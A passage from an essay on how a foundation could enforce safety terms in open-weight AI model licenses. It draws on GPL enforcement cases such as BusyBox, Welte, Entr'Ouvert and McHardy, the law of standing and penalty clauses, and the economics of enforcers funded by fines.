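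The filter clause protects a foundation no more than anybody else, so the foundation isn't an obvious beneficiary of it. The foundation has a much stronger claim under clause 3, which requires deployers to report serious harm directly to it. Like Vizio's customers, it would be asking for something the license entitles it to receive. A licensor could strengthen the foundation's position by also requiring deployers to send it their test scores and filter settings.

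### Naming the enforcer in the license

The dispute over the GPL's intent arose largely because the license doesn't say whether recipients can enforce it. A safety license can. Clause 6 of the model safety term already lets the foundation enforce the other clauses against anyone who has agreed to them, but a careful licensor would go further:

> Each deployer makes the promises in clauses 1 to 5 to the foundation as well as to the licensor. The foundation may enforce them in its own name and may ask a court to order compliance. If a deployer does not report its test score on time, it must pay the foundation the reasonable cost of running the test. No waiver, amendment or release by the licensor affects the foundation's rights unless the foundation agrees in writing.

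The first sentence makes the foundation a party to the promises, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to benefit it. The download page should name the foundation beside the button that users click to accept. The payment clause gives the foundation a modest financial claim, which courts are more likely to enforce than a large penalty unrelated to any loss. Neither the foundation nor the licensor can enforce the promises against deployers who never accept the license.

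The developer gives up much less under this wording than it would under an assignment. The foundation also gets less, because a contract can't create a right to sue for infringement. After *Silvers* and *Righthaven*, only a holder of the exclusive rights can seek the stronger remedies under copyright law.

In federal court, the foundation would also have to show that the breach had injured it. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Caring about AI safety isn't enough, and the foundation couldn't create an injury by spending money to monitor deployers. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing", rejecting a similar argument from medical groups that opposed an abortion drug.

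Courts disagree about whether a broken promise is an injury in itself. The Eighth Circuit has treated a broken contract as enough for a party to it to sue. But in 2023 the Seventh Circuit held that a breach without actual harm wasn't enough, in a case about a hospital that had shared patient records with Google. Under that rule, a foundation would have trouble suing over a missing filter before anyone was hurt, which is when it would most want to act. Its claim for the cost of a test would be safer, because an unpaid debt is a classic injury. But it would need a separate injury to get an order to restore the filter, since federal courts examine standing for each remedy.

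State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, and many are more flexible. That makes a court like the one in Orange County attractive for a foundation with only a contract claim. A deployer from another state might move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 was at stake. If the federal judge then found no injury, the judge would usually send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it, so the foundation would be delayed but could still pursue its claim.

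The foundation would still have to persuade the state court to give it a useful remedy. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to struggle to prove harm because its interest is in open-source principles rather than money, but notes that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

### When the licensor won't cooperate

A foundation with no rights of its own could pay for a licensor's lawsuit, as the Conservancy did for Hellwig. That works only while the licensor wants to sue. The licensor might prefer to forgive a large customer, or might lose interest in an old model that no longer earns money.

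If the foundation owns the copyright, the developer can't forgive a breach on its behalf. But under section 205 of the Copyright Act, a written nonexclusive license generally survives a later transfer of the copyright, so a cloud company that had already negotiated looser terms with the developer could keep them.

A foundation that relies on a contract is more exposed. California's Civil Code lets a beneficiary enforce a contract only until the parties rescind it, so the developer and a deployer could agree to cancel the safety term, perhaps before the foundation knew anything was wrong. The last sentence of the sample clause forbids such changes because the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a widely followed summary of American contract law, protects the beneficiary when the contract forbids them. Without that sentence, the *Restatement* would protect the foundation only once it had sued,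 relied on the promise, or accepted the promise at a party's request.

Even that sentence would not stop the developer from releasing the same weights again under the MIT license. Existing deployers would still owe the foundation what they had promised, but every new one could choose the permissive version. The foundation could prevent this only by holding the copyright or by having the developer promise not to re-release the weights that way. If the developer broke such a promise, the foundation could sue it, but could hardly take back permission from everyone who had already downloaded the model under the MIT license.

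Bankruptcy could lead to the same result, because a buyer might acquire the developer's copyrights and want as many users as possible. A foundation with an exclusive license has some protection under US law, because the Supreme Court held in *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019) that a bankrupt company can stop performing a license agreement but can't use bankruptcy to take back rights it has already granted. A foundation that owns the copyright is usually safer. However, if the developer donated the copyright while insolvent and went bankrupt within two years, the court could undo the gift. The foundation might also go bankrupt, and its creditors might then sell the copyright to someone with no interest in safety.

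The developer may be the deployer that most needs watching, since it often runs the largest service built on its own model. Moonshot could turn off the filter on its own servers without infringing copyright, because an owner needs no license to use its own work. It also wouldn't breach the model safety term, which binds only those who accept the license. A foundation could hold the developer to the same rules only if the developer agreed, either by transferring the copyright to the foundation and taking a license back on those terms, or by signing a separate contract to follow them.

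## What has enforcement of open-source licenses achieved?

An enforcer with a clear right to sue still has to find violations, prove them and get companies to change. Free-software groups have done this for more than twenty years, mostly using copyrights that courts readily accept. They often get the source code they ask for, sometimes after years of delay. A safety foundation would probably get worse results, because a copyleft violation is easier to prove and repair than a missing safety filter.

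### How a typical case proceeds

Cases usually begin with a private complaint, often from a customer who couldn't get a product's source code. The enforcer then checks whether the product contains copyleft software. Jaeger (2010), a lawyer who brings these cases, describes several ways to do this in *Enforcement of the GNU GPL in Germany and Europe*. Manufacturers often post software updates on their websites, and a text search of an update file may turn up a copyright notice or an error message from a known program. If there is no such file, an engineer can open the device, look for a serial port and solder on a connector to copy the software. Volunteers have also found GPL code in software that some companies had encrypted to hide it.

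Next, the enforcer writes to the company. In Germany, enforcers typically demand a written promise to stop distributing the product unless the company follows the license. They also ask the company to pay for the investigation and to name its supplier and commercial customers, so that they can check the rest of the distribution chain. Jaeger reports that the vast majority of companies agree to stop and pay.

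Enforcers sue when this fails. In *Best Buy, Samsung, Westinghouse, And Eleven Other Brands Named In SFLC Lawsuit* (2009), the Software Freedom Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, called its largest lawsuit a "last resort" and said the defendants had ignored the firm or failed to respond meaningfully. Even then, the main aim is to get the code to everyone who received the program. In *More GPL Enforcement Progress*, Kuhn (2010) treats an order to stop distribution as the fallback when companies won't cooperate. A safety foundation might reverse these priorities, since it would often prefer to have an unsafe model taken offline.

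The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy set out their approach in the 2015 Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement. The Principles put compliance ahead of money and forbid enforcers to accept payment for overlooking a violation. They recommend keeping early talks confidential, because companies tend to cooperate more readily when nobody has accused them in public. They also recommend giving companies that violate version 2 of the GPL the more forgiving treatment in version 3.

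Under version 2, a violation ends the license automatically, and the text gives the violator no way to regain it. Version 3 restores the license permanently if a first-time violator fixes the problem within 30 days of receiving a copyright holder's notice. A company that stops violating the license before anyone complains also keeps its rights, unless a copyright holder objects within 60 days.

In November 2017, Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook promised to apply the same rules to their own software licensed under version 2 of the GPL. Dozens of companies later joined this GPL Cooperation Commitment. It was partly a reaction to Patrick McHardy, a Linux developer whose letters asked companies to promise penalties payable to him personally, as *Opposing the Monetization of Linux* recounts. But the Commitment binds only those who make it, so other copyright holders can still sue over violations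 of version 2 without giving a company time to fix the problem.

### Cisco and BusyBox

In 2003, the Free Software Foundation began looking into complaints about a router made by Linksys, part of Cisco, according to Computerwoche's *Cisco settles lawsuit with Free Software Foundation*. Customers said they weren't getting all the source code the license entitled them to. The Foundation negotiated for about five years before suing in December 2008, and the two sides settled in May 2009.

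The Software Freedom Law Center's *FSF and Cisco Settle GPL Dispute* (2009) reports that Cisco agreed to appoint a director to oversee Linksys's compliance and report periodically to the Free Software Foundation. Cisco also agreed to notify earlier customers of their rights, keep the source code for current products freely available and give the Foundation an undisclosed sum. The reporting duty gave a private group some of the information a regulator might demand, but only after a long dispute over a suspected violation.

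The BusyBox cases moved much faster. BusyBox is a collection of small utilities found in many Linux devices. Two of its developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, filed the first American GPL lawsuit, against Monsoon Multimedia, on September 19, 2007, and Monsoon settled within six weeks. The Software Freedom Law Center's *BusyBox Developers and Monsoon Multimedia Agree to Dismiss GPL Lawsuit* (2007) describes terms that became a pattern: Monsoon would appoint a compliance officer, publish the code, notify earlier recipients and pay an undisclosed sum.

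A suit filed against Verizon in December 2007 ended in just over three months. Verizon had distributed BusyBox in equipment made by Actiontec. The Software Freedom Law Center's *BusyBox Developers Agree To End GPL Lawsuit Against Verizon* (2008) reports that Actiontec accepted the compliance duties and paid. Suing the better-known distributor put pressure on its supplier. Xterasys, which made networking equipment, had to stop distributing BusyBox until the Software Freedom Law Center checked the published source code. An AI enforcer could use a similar arrangement to keep a model offline until the deployer restores the model's filter.

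In December 2009 the Conservancy and Andersen sued 14 electronics companies at once, including Samsung, JVC and Best Buy, over nearly 20 products. By August 2010, 13 of them had settled or were in productive talks, according to Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again*.

The exception was Westinghouse Digital, which had stopped taking part in the case and begun a California alternative to bankruptcy. On July 27, 2010, the court entered a default judgment against it. The court awarded $30,000 in statutory damages and tripled that to $90,000 because Westinghouse had knowingly continued to infringe, as Out-Law News' *US court backs open source licence over TV maker's restrictions* explains. Westinghouse also owed $47,865 in legal fees and costs, according to LWN's *BusyBox and the GPL Prevail Again (Groklaw)*. It had to hand over its remaining TVs containing BusyBox to the plaintiffs, who planned to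 give the TVs to charity.

The Conservancy's *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010) calls the order the first American injunction that permanently stopped a GPL violator from distributing noncompliant software. The order has limited value as a precedent because nobody argued the other side. The defendant's finances make it doubtful that the plaintiffs could collect the full award.

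### Harald Welte's cases in Germany

Harald Welte, a Linux developer, founded gpl-violations.org after companies ignored his letters or negotiated so slowly that they published the code only after their products had left the market. German courts gave him a faster option. On April 1, 2004, he asked a Munich court for a preliminary injunction against Sitecom, a maker of wireless routers, and the court granted it the next day. It upheld the order after a hearing in May. Jaeger explains that German courts generally treat continuing infringement as urgent, but the copyright owner must also act quickly. Munich's courts allow one month after the owner learns of the infringement.

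In 2006 Welte sued the German subsidiary of D-Link over a storage device. D-Link had already agreed to stop distributing the device in breach of the license, but it refused to pay his expenses and said it didn't consider the GPL binding. The Frankfurt court ordered it to pay €2,871.44, according to the translated judgment in *German-GPL victorious in Frankfurt district court* (Terekhov, 2006). This covered €141.34 for the device, the cost of analyzing the software and most of his lawyer's fee. The court also ordered D-Link to disclose how many of the devices it had bought and sold, along with its suppliers and business customers for them.

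The court rejected D-Link's argument that the GPL wasn't binding, reasoning that without a binding license D-Link had no permission to copy the programs at all. A safety foundation could use the same reasoning only if copyright covers model weights. The free-software cases offer little guidance on whether it does, because they involved ordinary software written by people.

Welte asked D-Link only to stop infringing and repay his costs, although his project had been finding violations by the company since September 2004. *Harald Welte speaking at Black Duck Korea Open Source Conference* (gpl-violations.org, 2016), the project's collected news page, records his remark: "I start to wonder whether they actually deserve such a mild strategy." A company that expects to pay only the enforcer's costs if caught has little reason to check its products in advance. D-Link's record suggests that seeking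 no damages is a poor deterrent, though it doesn't prove that higher damages would have worked better.

Another repeat violator, FANTEC, lost a court case to Welte in Hamburg in 2013. Volunteers at a Berlin workshop had found that its media player contained a firewall program missing from the source code FANTEC supplied. FANTEC had relied on its suppliers' assurances, which the court held was negligent. The court ordered the company to pay a penalty and legal costs and to disclose its distribution chain.

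German practice suggests a partial way around the copyright problem. A company that signs a promise to stop violating a license, with a penalty for repeat violations, makes a new contract with the enforcer, who can then sue over the next breach without relying only on the original license. A safety foundation could ask deployers for a similar promise, but deployers who knew its copyright was doubtful would have less reason to sign.

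### Thirteen years against Orange

Entr'Ouvert, a French cooperative with 19 employee-owners, writes Lasso, a program that lets people use one login for several websites. The cooperative offers Lasso free under the GPL or for a fee under a commercial license. The telecommunications company Orange used the free version in an identity system it supplied for a French government website. Entr'Ouvert believed that Orange had broken the GPL by building Lasso into a product it sold on its own terms.

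The chronology in *Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2024) is discouraging for small enforcers. Entr'Ouvert sued on April 29, 2011. A judge appointed a technical expert in 2013, and the expert's report took until October 2017. In 2019 the court rejected the infringement claim because it considered Orange's alleged wrong a breach of contract rather than infringement. It ordered Entr'Ouvert to pay the expert's fees and €14,000 toward the defendants' legal costs. On appeal in 2021, Entr'Ouvert won €150,000 for unfair exploitation of its work, but the infringement claim failed again.

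In 2022, France's highest civil court reversed the ruling on infringement, and the Paris appeal court found for Entr'Ouvert on February 14, 2024. *French Court Issues Damages Award for Violation of GPL* (2024), on Heather Meeker's blog, reports €500,000 in compensation and €150,000 for moral damage. DLA Piper (2024) also lists €150,000 of Orange's profits and €60,000 for legal costs. Entr'Ouvert had asked for €4 million in damages and profits. The government website had closed in July 2016, so no order in 2024 could have helped its users. Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024) attributes the delay to attempted mediation and the series of appeals.

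The French court's 2022 ruling helps enforcers who hold a valid copyright. In 2019, the CJEU had held that breaking a software license can count as infringement under EU enforcement rules if the broken clause concerns the owner's intellectual property rights. The French court noted that a contract claim generally limits damages to foreseeable losses and doesn't allow the physical seizure of evidence, so it let the copyright owner sue for infringement.

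Entr'Ouvert used this kind of procedure at Orange's headquarters before it sued. A foundation could try the same to find out whether a deployer's servers ran the required filter, which an outsider might otherwise be unable to prove. The foundation would first need some evidence of a breach, and would have to show that the filter clause concerned copyright.

Entr'Ouvert could also cite the price of its commercial license. Jaeger notes that developers who sell a paid version can easily show what a violator should have paid. A safety licensor has no such price for an unfiltered model, and selling that model would defeat the purpose of its license.

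### The AVM router case

Sebastian Steck bought a router in May 2021 from AVM, Germany's largest maker of home routers. AVM sent him source code, but he couldn't get it to compile and run on the device. With a grant from the Conservancy, he sued in Berlin in July 2023 under the Lesser GPL, a related license used mainly for software libraries. AVM gave him the missing information some months later and paid his lawyers.

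heise online's *Confusion after lawsuit against AVM over Fritzbox firmware* reports that Steck withdrew the suit against AVM without a verdict, so no court decided whether the license gives users the right to install modified software permanently. The Conservancy's *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) overstates the law by presenting the outcome as establishing that right. AVM said that its code had been sufficient all along, that the error messages pointed to Steck's inexperience and that it had paid the fees voluntarily.

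Steck still got the missing items, including an undocumented setting needed to compile the code and instructions for loading the result onto the router. The Conservancy published the fuller version of the code so that other owners could use it. But OpenWrt, a project that makes replacement software for routers, told heise that AVM was still withholding code for other programs, which AVM denied. Even a successful case may secure the code for only the product and programs named in the complaint.

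### How many violations can enforcers handle?

By February 2006, gpl-violations.org had helped resolve more than 60 violations in 24 months, including one in the network equipment that Austria's health card system placed in doctors' offices. Later that year it reported more than 100 in 30 months, or roughly 40 a year. The Software Freedom Law Center handled over a hundred compliance matters from its founding in 2005 to the end of 2009. By its own count, it had sued only six companies before its suit against the 14 electronics firms, and most of the other matters ended in voluntary compliance.

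The Conservancy's more recent experience seems less encouraging. When it announced the AVM result, it complained that such companies usually ignore users' requests until someone sues. Both accounts could be true, since a company may answer a lawyer's letter after ignoring a customer's email. Both also come from enforcers describing their own work, and nobody knows how many violations went unreported.

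These organizations have been very small. A single volunteer-led team did most of the work at gpl-violations.org. Armijn Hemel handled incoming reports and technical checks there for more than seven years, and the project later went dormant while Welte was busy with other things. Its European partner, the Freedom Task Force, once sought help to hire a second full-time employee. The Conservancy recently raised at least $250,000 in a summer campaign and planned to spend part of it on a full-time litigator. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, reports that donors met a matching pledge of $211,939, the largest the Conservancy had ever had.

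One stubborn defendant can take up much of that capacity. Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, said in a talk that the group first heard about Vizio in 2012 but didn't buy a TV to investigate until 2018. Vizio then sent six incomplete versions of the source code before it stopped replying. By the time of the talk, the court file had 710 entries, and Vizio's lawyers had questioned Gingerich for ten hours. Walmart now owns Vizio, which it bought for $2 billion.

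In 2025, McDuff and colleagues counted about 78,000 models on Hugging Face with licenses that restricted their use. If only 1% of these models each led to one case against a deployer for breaking the license, an enforcer working at Welte's pace would need nearly 20 years to handle them. The enforcer could focus on the few models capable of serious harm, but would still need to find out which deployers were misusing them.

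### Why copyleft is easier to enforce

The GPL mainly requires a violator to hand over source code that it or its supplier normally already has. Companies can still argue about whether the code is complete, as AVM did, but an engineer can try to compile it and see what is missing. Clause 2 of the model safety term, which requires deployers to test modified models and publish the scores, most resembles this duty. The filter clause is harder to enforce because the duty is continuing, and a deployer can comply one day and turn the filter off the next. Under the ban on cyberattacks, the enforcer has nothing to request or inspect.

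A shipped product also preserves the evidence. D-Link couldn't alter the storage device Welte had bought, and he said the analysis took four hours. The company in the running example runs its model on its own servers and can change it at any time. A foundation could more easily get evidence against people who upload modified weights to a public site, because it could download a copy and test it as Welte tested devices.

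Source code is often still useful when it is released late. Linksys's release of its router code in 2003 gave volunteers the starting point for OpenWrt, which people still install on routers. Late releases are less useful once a product has gone off sale, as Welte found, but they can still help people who own the device. However, a deployer that restores its model's filter after a cyberattack doesn't help the victims of that attack.

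The GPL's 30-day grace period would therefore work much better for an unpublished test score than for a missing filter. A safety license could give deployers 30 days to publish a score but require them to take an unfiltered model offline immediately. Careless deployers would still get a chance to correct their mistakes, and their users would face less risk in the meantime.

Many companies also want others to obey the GPL. Jaeger points out that the license stops competitors from taking shared software and keeping their improvements to themselves. IBM and Red Hat have built large businesses on Linux, and they benefit when other companies publish their changes. Deployers that pay to run a safety filter might likewise want the foundation to enforce its license against rivals that save money by leaving the filter out.

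But deployers could also switch to a model with a permissive license. Most device makers would find it very hard to replace Linux, whereas a deployer can often try another open-weight model by changing a few settings. The history of BusyBox, which was easier to replace than Linux, suggests what could happen. Landley came to regret the lawsuits and developed Toybox, a permissively licensed alternative that Google adopted for Android. A safety foundation that enforced its terms vigorously might push deployers toward models with no safety terms, unless the licensor's model was clearly better.

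Enforcement also can't make companies share the purpose of a license. Welte argued in 2016 that compliance is only the "bare legal minimum" and that free-software developers want companies to join in the work. A deployer could similarly run the required filter and publish its test score while ignoring dangers the license doesn't mention.

### The record for AI model licenses

AI developers have hardly begun to enforce their licenses. The only enforcement that Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 was the suspension of some accounts on hosted platforms, which doesn't affect people who run downloaded weights.

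A dispute in March 2026 at least showed how a violation might be discovered. On March 19, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer had intercepted traffic from Cursor's software and found a model identifier containing the text "kimi-k2p5". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed the connection, and that one of its vice presidents said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base.

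Kimi K2.5's license has the same kind of display rule as K3's, with a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* estimates Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, more than eight times that threshold. Cursor seems to have breached the license unless a separate agreement replaced the display rule. Such an agreement might exist, since Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* reports that Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the two had an authorized commercial partnership.

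Public pressure got Cursor to name its base model within days, far faster than any of the lawsuits over source code. But the developer identified the model only because of a label that Cursor could have changed before the launch. The label also identified only the base model, so a safety foundation couldn't have used it to check whether Cursor had kept a required filter running. And Moonshot, which had a business relationship with Cursor, celebrated the product rather than complaining about the missing credit.

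## What happens when an enforcer is funded by the fines it collects?

Free-software enforcers have stayed small partly because they ask violators for so little money. CAITE, the proposal for one trusted enforcement body, would let that body fine offenders, which would both deter violations and give it an income. But a private body can't impose fines on its own authority. It can collect money from a deployer only if a court awards it damages or the deployer has agreed to pay, and courts don't enforce every such agreement.

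### Penalty clauses in three countries

American courts enforce liquidated damages, which are sums the parties fix in advance to cover a loss, but not penalties meant to scare a party into keeping a promise. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it.

If the model safety term set a penalty of $100,000 per breach, the foundation would struggle to defend that figure in an American court, because its own losses from a breach are close to zero. Meeker (2017), in *Patrick McHardy and copyright profiteering*, notes that even American settlement agreements rarely specify penalties for breaking them.

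The rule doesn't stop anyone from settling a claim they already have. If copyright covers the weights and the foundation owns it, the foundation can ask for money to drop an infringement suit, and the risk of statutory damages would support a large settlement. An American enforcer's "fines" would therefore mostly be settlements and depend on the doubtful copyright.

English law is more generous to the party enforcing a contract. In *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), a businessman sold a large stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, the contract stripped him of about $44 million that the buyer still owed him for the stake. The UK Supreme Court upheld the clause. According to its press summary, a term is a penalty if the burden it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. That interest can go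 beyond compensation, as the law firm CMS's *Supreme Court clarifies the position on penalty clauses* explains, but according to the Estates Gazette report of the case, nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side.

In the same judgment, the court decided a second case, about an £85 charge for overstaying a free two-hour limit in a car park. ParkingEye, which ran the car park, lost nothing when a driver stayed too long, and its income came from charges like this one. The court upheld the charge because it kept spaces free for other visitors and paid for the scheme. A safety foundation could argue much the same about a filter that protects strangers, though it would have to justify charging far more than £85.

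German law is the most favorable to an enforcer. A company that has infringed a copyright can usually avoid an injunction only by signing a promise to stop and to pay a penalty if it infringes again. Marcus von Welser, a lawyer who defends companies against such claims, explains in *Opposing the Monetization of Linux* that the copyright owner often sets the amount, subject to court review. The Civil Code lets courts reduce a disproportionate penalty, but the Commercial Code denies that protection to merchants who promise a penalty in the course of business. A court can still reduce a wildly excessive sum on grounds of good faith.

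The alternative to signing is an injunction, and the fines for breaking one can reach €250,000 per violation. Those fines go to the state, whereas the contractual penalty goes to the copyright owner. An owner who wants income therefore has good reason to prefer a signed agreement over an injunction.

### Paying enforcers by results

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) made the classic case for letting private enforcers keep the fines they collect. Private firms would investigate and prosecute offenders, keeping the whole fine if they won and paying the defendant's legal costs if they lost. One attraction was that this would reduce bribery. A salaried police officer gains little from a conviction, so an offender facing a $10,000 fine can offer a $2,000 bribe that leaves them both better off. An enforcer who expects to keep the $10,000 would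 turn the bribe down.

For centuries, England relied on bounties and on fines that the Crown shared with whoever caught the offender, but it gradually abandoned the system in the nineteenth century. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) gave an economic reason why such systems might waste money.

Let p be the chance of catching an offender, F the fine and H the harm each offense does. An offender expects to pay p × F on average, and a simple rule for setting the fine is to make that equal the harm:

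p × F = H

If a violation causes $10,000 of harm and enforcers catch every offender, the right fine is $10,000. But catching every offender is expensive. A public agency can deter violations equally well by catching one offender in ten and fining that one $100,000, which saves most of the cost of policing.

A private enforcer that keeps the $100,000 fine has no reason to stop at catching one offender in ten. It profits from catching one more as long as doing so costs less than $100,000, even though the offense did only $10,000 of harm. If enforcers catch three in ten, offenders expect to pay $30,000, three times the harm they cause. In Landes and Posner's model, enforcers who compete for cases keep spending until their total costs equal the total fines.

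A foundation funded by the fines it collects under a model license could spend heavily on small breaches and frighten deployers away from harmless uses. Landes and Posner compare private enforcers with an ideal public agency. They don't conclude that public enforcement is better in practice, because real agencies also make mistakes.

Private enforcers can also do too little. The economist Mitchell Polinsky made this argument in 1980, and *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on monitoring, strengthens it. An enforcer that lives on fines needs people to keep breaking the rules. Its income is

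N × p × F − C

where N is the number of offenses and C is the cost of policing. When p rises, N falls, because fewer people take the risk.

Suppose the foundation polices 100 deployers and the penalty for a violation is $100,000. With light policing, 50 deployers break the rules and the foundation catches 20% of them, so it collects ten penalties, or $1 million. With strict policing, only five deployers break the rules and it catches 80% of them, so it collects four penalties, or $400,000, after spending more on monitoring. If each violation does $200,000 of harm, strict policing prevents $9 million more harm than light policing, but the foundation earns less than half as much.

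### Which cases would pay?

An enforcer can make both errors at once, because the profit differs so much from case to case. For a single case, the enforcer's expected gain is

qF − c

where q is the chance of collecting the penalty, F is the penalty and c is the cost of the case. Suppose again that the penalty is $100,000, and that each case costs $40,000.

The foundation would expect to gain $50,000 by pursuing a start-up that omitted a notice the license requires, because the start-up has money, a public address and a product on sale, and the chance of collecting is 90%. It would expect to lose $39,000 by pursuing an anonymous group that is using the model to attack hospitals, since it would have only a 1% chance of collecting.

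The formula leaves out the harm from the breach. Suppose that winning the notice case would prevent $1,000 of harm and stopping the group would prevent $10 million. For the public, the penalty only moves money from one party to another, so the cost of a case should be compared with the harm it is likely to prevent.

| | Start-up that omitted a notice | Anonymous group attacking hospitals |
|---|---|---|
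| Chance of success | 90% | 1% |
| Enforcer's expected gain | $50,000 | −$39,000 |
| Harm prevented by a successful case | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Expected harm prevented, minus cost | −$39,100 | $60,000 |

With these numbers, the enforcer would profit from the wasteful case and lose money on the worthwhile one. The figures are invented, and they leave out the chance that punishing one start-up makes others more careful. They probably understate the foundation's costs, since tracing an anonymous group would usually cost more than a routine claim against a known company.

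A higher penalty doesn't solve the problem. The foundation would need a $4 million penalty to break even on the group, and the same clause would then make the start-up's missing notice worth more than $3.5 million to it. No American court is likely to enforce such a penalty.

Public agencies often ignore minor violations. Landes and Posner argue that this is useful because a broadly worded rule nearly always forbids some conduct that its drafters didn't mean to cover. Police ignore trivial traffic offenses, and building inspectors overlook old requirements when strict enforcement would stop construction. An enforcer funded by fines would bring any profitable case. If two offenses carry the same fine and cost the same to prove, the enforcer has no financial reason to pursue the more harmful one first.

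An enforcer funded by fines may also have a reason to wait. Landes and Posner point out that an enforcer who learns of a planned crime could let it happen, because the completed crime carries the heavier penalty. If the license charged deployers for each day without a filter, a foundation that noticed the violation on the first day would earn more by waiting until the thirtieth to contact the deployer.

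### Patrick McHardy's undertakings

Patrick McHardy's claims against companies that used Linux show how this can work. McHardy had chaired the core team of Netfilter, the part of Linux that controls network traffic. Meeker estimates that he wrote well under 0.25% of the Linux kernel, the program's core. Companies still had reason to take his claims seriously, because almost every company that sells a device running Linux distributes some version of his code.

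Von Welser describes a sequence of three stages. McHardy first wrote to a company about one obvious violation of the GPL, such as missing source code. The company could easily fix it, and his initial demands were modest, so signing his undertaking looked cheaper than going to court. By signing, the company promised to pay a penalty if it violated the license again.

McHardy then returned with another violation. Under German law, a company that breaks its undertaking has to sign a new one with a higher penalty, so the second undertaking set a minimum penalty. In the last stage, he alleged many violations at once and often asked for at least €10,000 for each. The IPKat (2019), a legal blog, reports that he went back to the same companies repeatedly and raised one violation at a time. Confidentiality terms in some undertakings made it hard for the companies to work together.

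According to von Welser, most companies had started to improve their compliance by the last stage because they wanted to avoid the penalties. That is good evidence that penalties work as a deterrent. It also meant that easy violations were running out, so later claims were about more obscure ones. In one example, a company had offered its source code but failed to mention that the offer would stay open for three years.

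Companies that signed the undertakings promised McHardy that they would follow the GPL for all of Linux, so he could claim a penalty over code that other people had written. A dishonest safety foundation could use a similar undertaking to claim penalties under the license's vaguest terms. For example, it could claim $100,000 from a deployer who had signed and then merely compressed the weights without publishing a new test score.

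No public accounts show how much McHardy earned. Meeker cites a report that he approached more than 50 companies, but adds that the report is hard to verify because many German court records aren't public. Geniatech, a company he sued, told a court that he had acted in more than 38 cases, had demanded €1.8 million in at least one of them and had collected over €2 million in total. Harald Welte, who attended the hearing, stresses that the judges repeated these figures without assessing them (Welte (2018), in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing*). The presiding judge did say that a lawyer he knew had phoned and told him companies were paying large penalties in related cases.

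Other developers tried persuasion first. The Software Freedom Conservancy had a promising conversation with McHardy in 2014 about working together, but Kühn and Sandler (2016), in *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work*, report that he then stopped answering. In July 2016 his colleagues suspended him from Netfilter's core team. Coughlan (2017), in *The Rise of Copyright Trolls*, quotes the announcement, in which they called the suspension "a grave step" and the first in the project's history. The suspension did not affect his copyrights, so he could keep enforcing them.

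In July 2017, McHardy bought one of Geniatech's satellite television receivers and found it came without the source code. The company fixed the violation but refused to sign his undertaking. He declared its license to his code terminated and got an injunction from a Cologne court, which hadn't heard Geniatech's side. The order even barred the company from linking to any version of Linux that didn't meet the GPL's terms.

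The appeal court disagreed at a hearing on March 7, 2018. The judges thought McHardy had only edited an existing program, so he could make claims about his own contributions but not about Linux as a whole. He hadn't shown what those contributions were or that Geniatech had used them. Hellwig had failed against VMware for much the same reasons. Geniatech's defense included sworn statements from two well-known Linux developers. The judges also indicated that McHardy's claims might be an abuse of law if he was running a business that profited from other people's licensing mistakes.

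McHardy's lawyer telephoned him during a break and then withdrew the request for the injunction. McHardy had to pay both sides' costs. Because of the withdrawal, the appeal court gave no ruling, so other companies had no precedent to cite. Under German procedure, a claimant can drop a case that is going badly, without the defendant's consent, and try again elsewhere. Von Welser lists this among the features that attract such claims.

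Welte and two other Netfilter developers stopped McHardy by suing him in 2020. The parties settled on terms set out in the District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022). None of the four may now enforce rights in the Linux kernel or Netfilter's programs without the consent of a majority of the active core team members who vote. A request fails if it doesn't win a majority within two weeks. The rule also covers penalties under undertakings that companies had already signed, and a company can raise the lack of consent as a defense.

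The settlement exempted two cases in the Hamburg courts and doesn't require McHardy to return any money. The three plaintiffs paid the costs of the proceedings and announced the settlement in January 2022, five and a half years after the suspension. Netfilter's *Settlement with Patrick McHardy* (2022) adds that companies still have to comply with the license.

McHardy's methods are partly defensible. The companies he wrote to had often broken the license, and some then broke promises they had signed. A commenter on Meeker's article objected that it never explained why McHardy's conduct was profiteering, and that someone has to stop violators. Welte's gentler approach had left D-Link with little reason to change. Even so, Welte thinks large penalties are acceptable only if the enforcer acts in the open and gives the money away. The strongest evidence against McHardy is that he acted in secret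 and held back claims. An enforcer who mainly wanted compliance would have listed every violation in the first letter.

Righthaven also tried to support itself through copyright claims, by suing over newspaper articles. A safety foundation could fall into the same habits without being greedy, because if penalties pay its staff, its directors will notice which cases keep it funded.

### Other ways to pay for enforcement

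An enforcer funded by donations doesn't depend on its cases for income. Kühn and Sandler report that the Conservancy's settlements usually don't cover even the staff costs of enforcement, and that by July 2016 it hadn't received any enforcement income since its 2012 financial year. As an American charity, it can't enrich the people who run it, and it must file public accounts showing what it earns and spends on enforcement.

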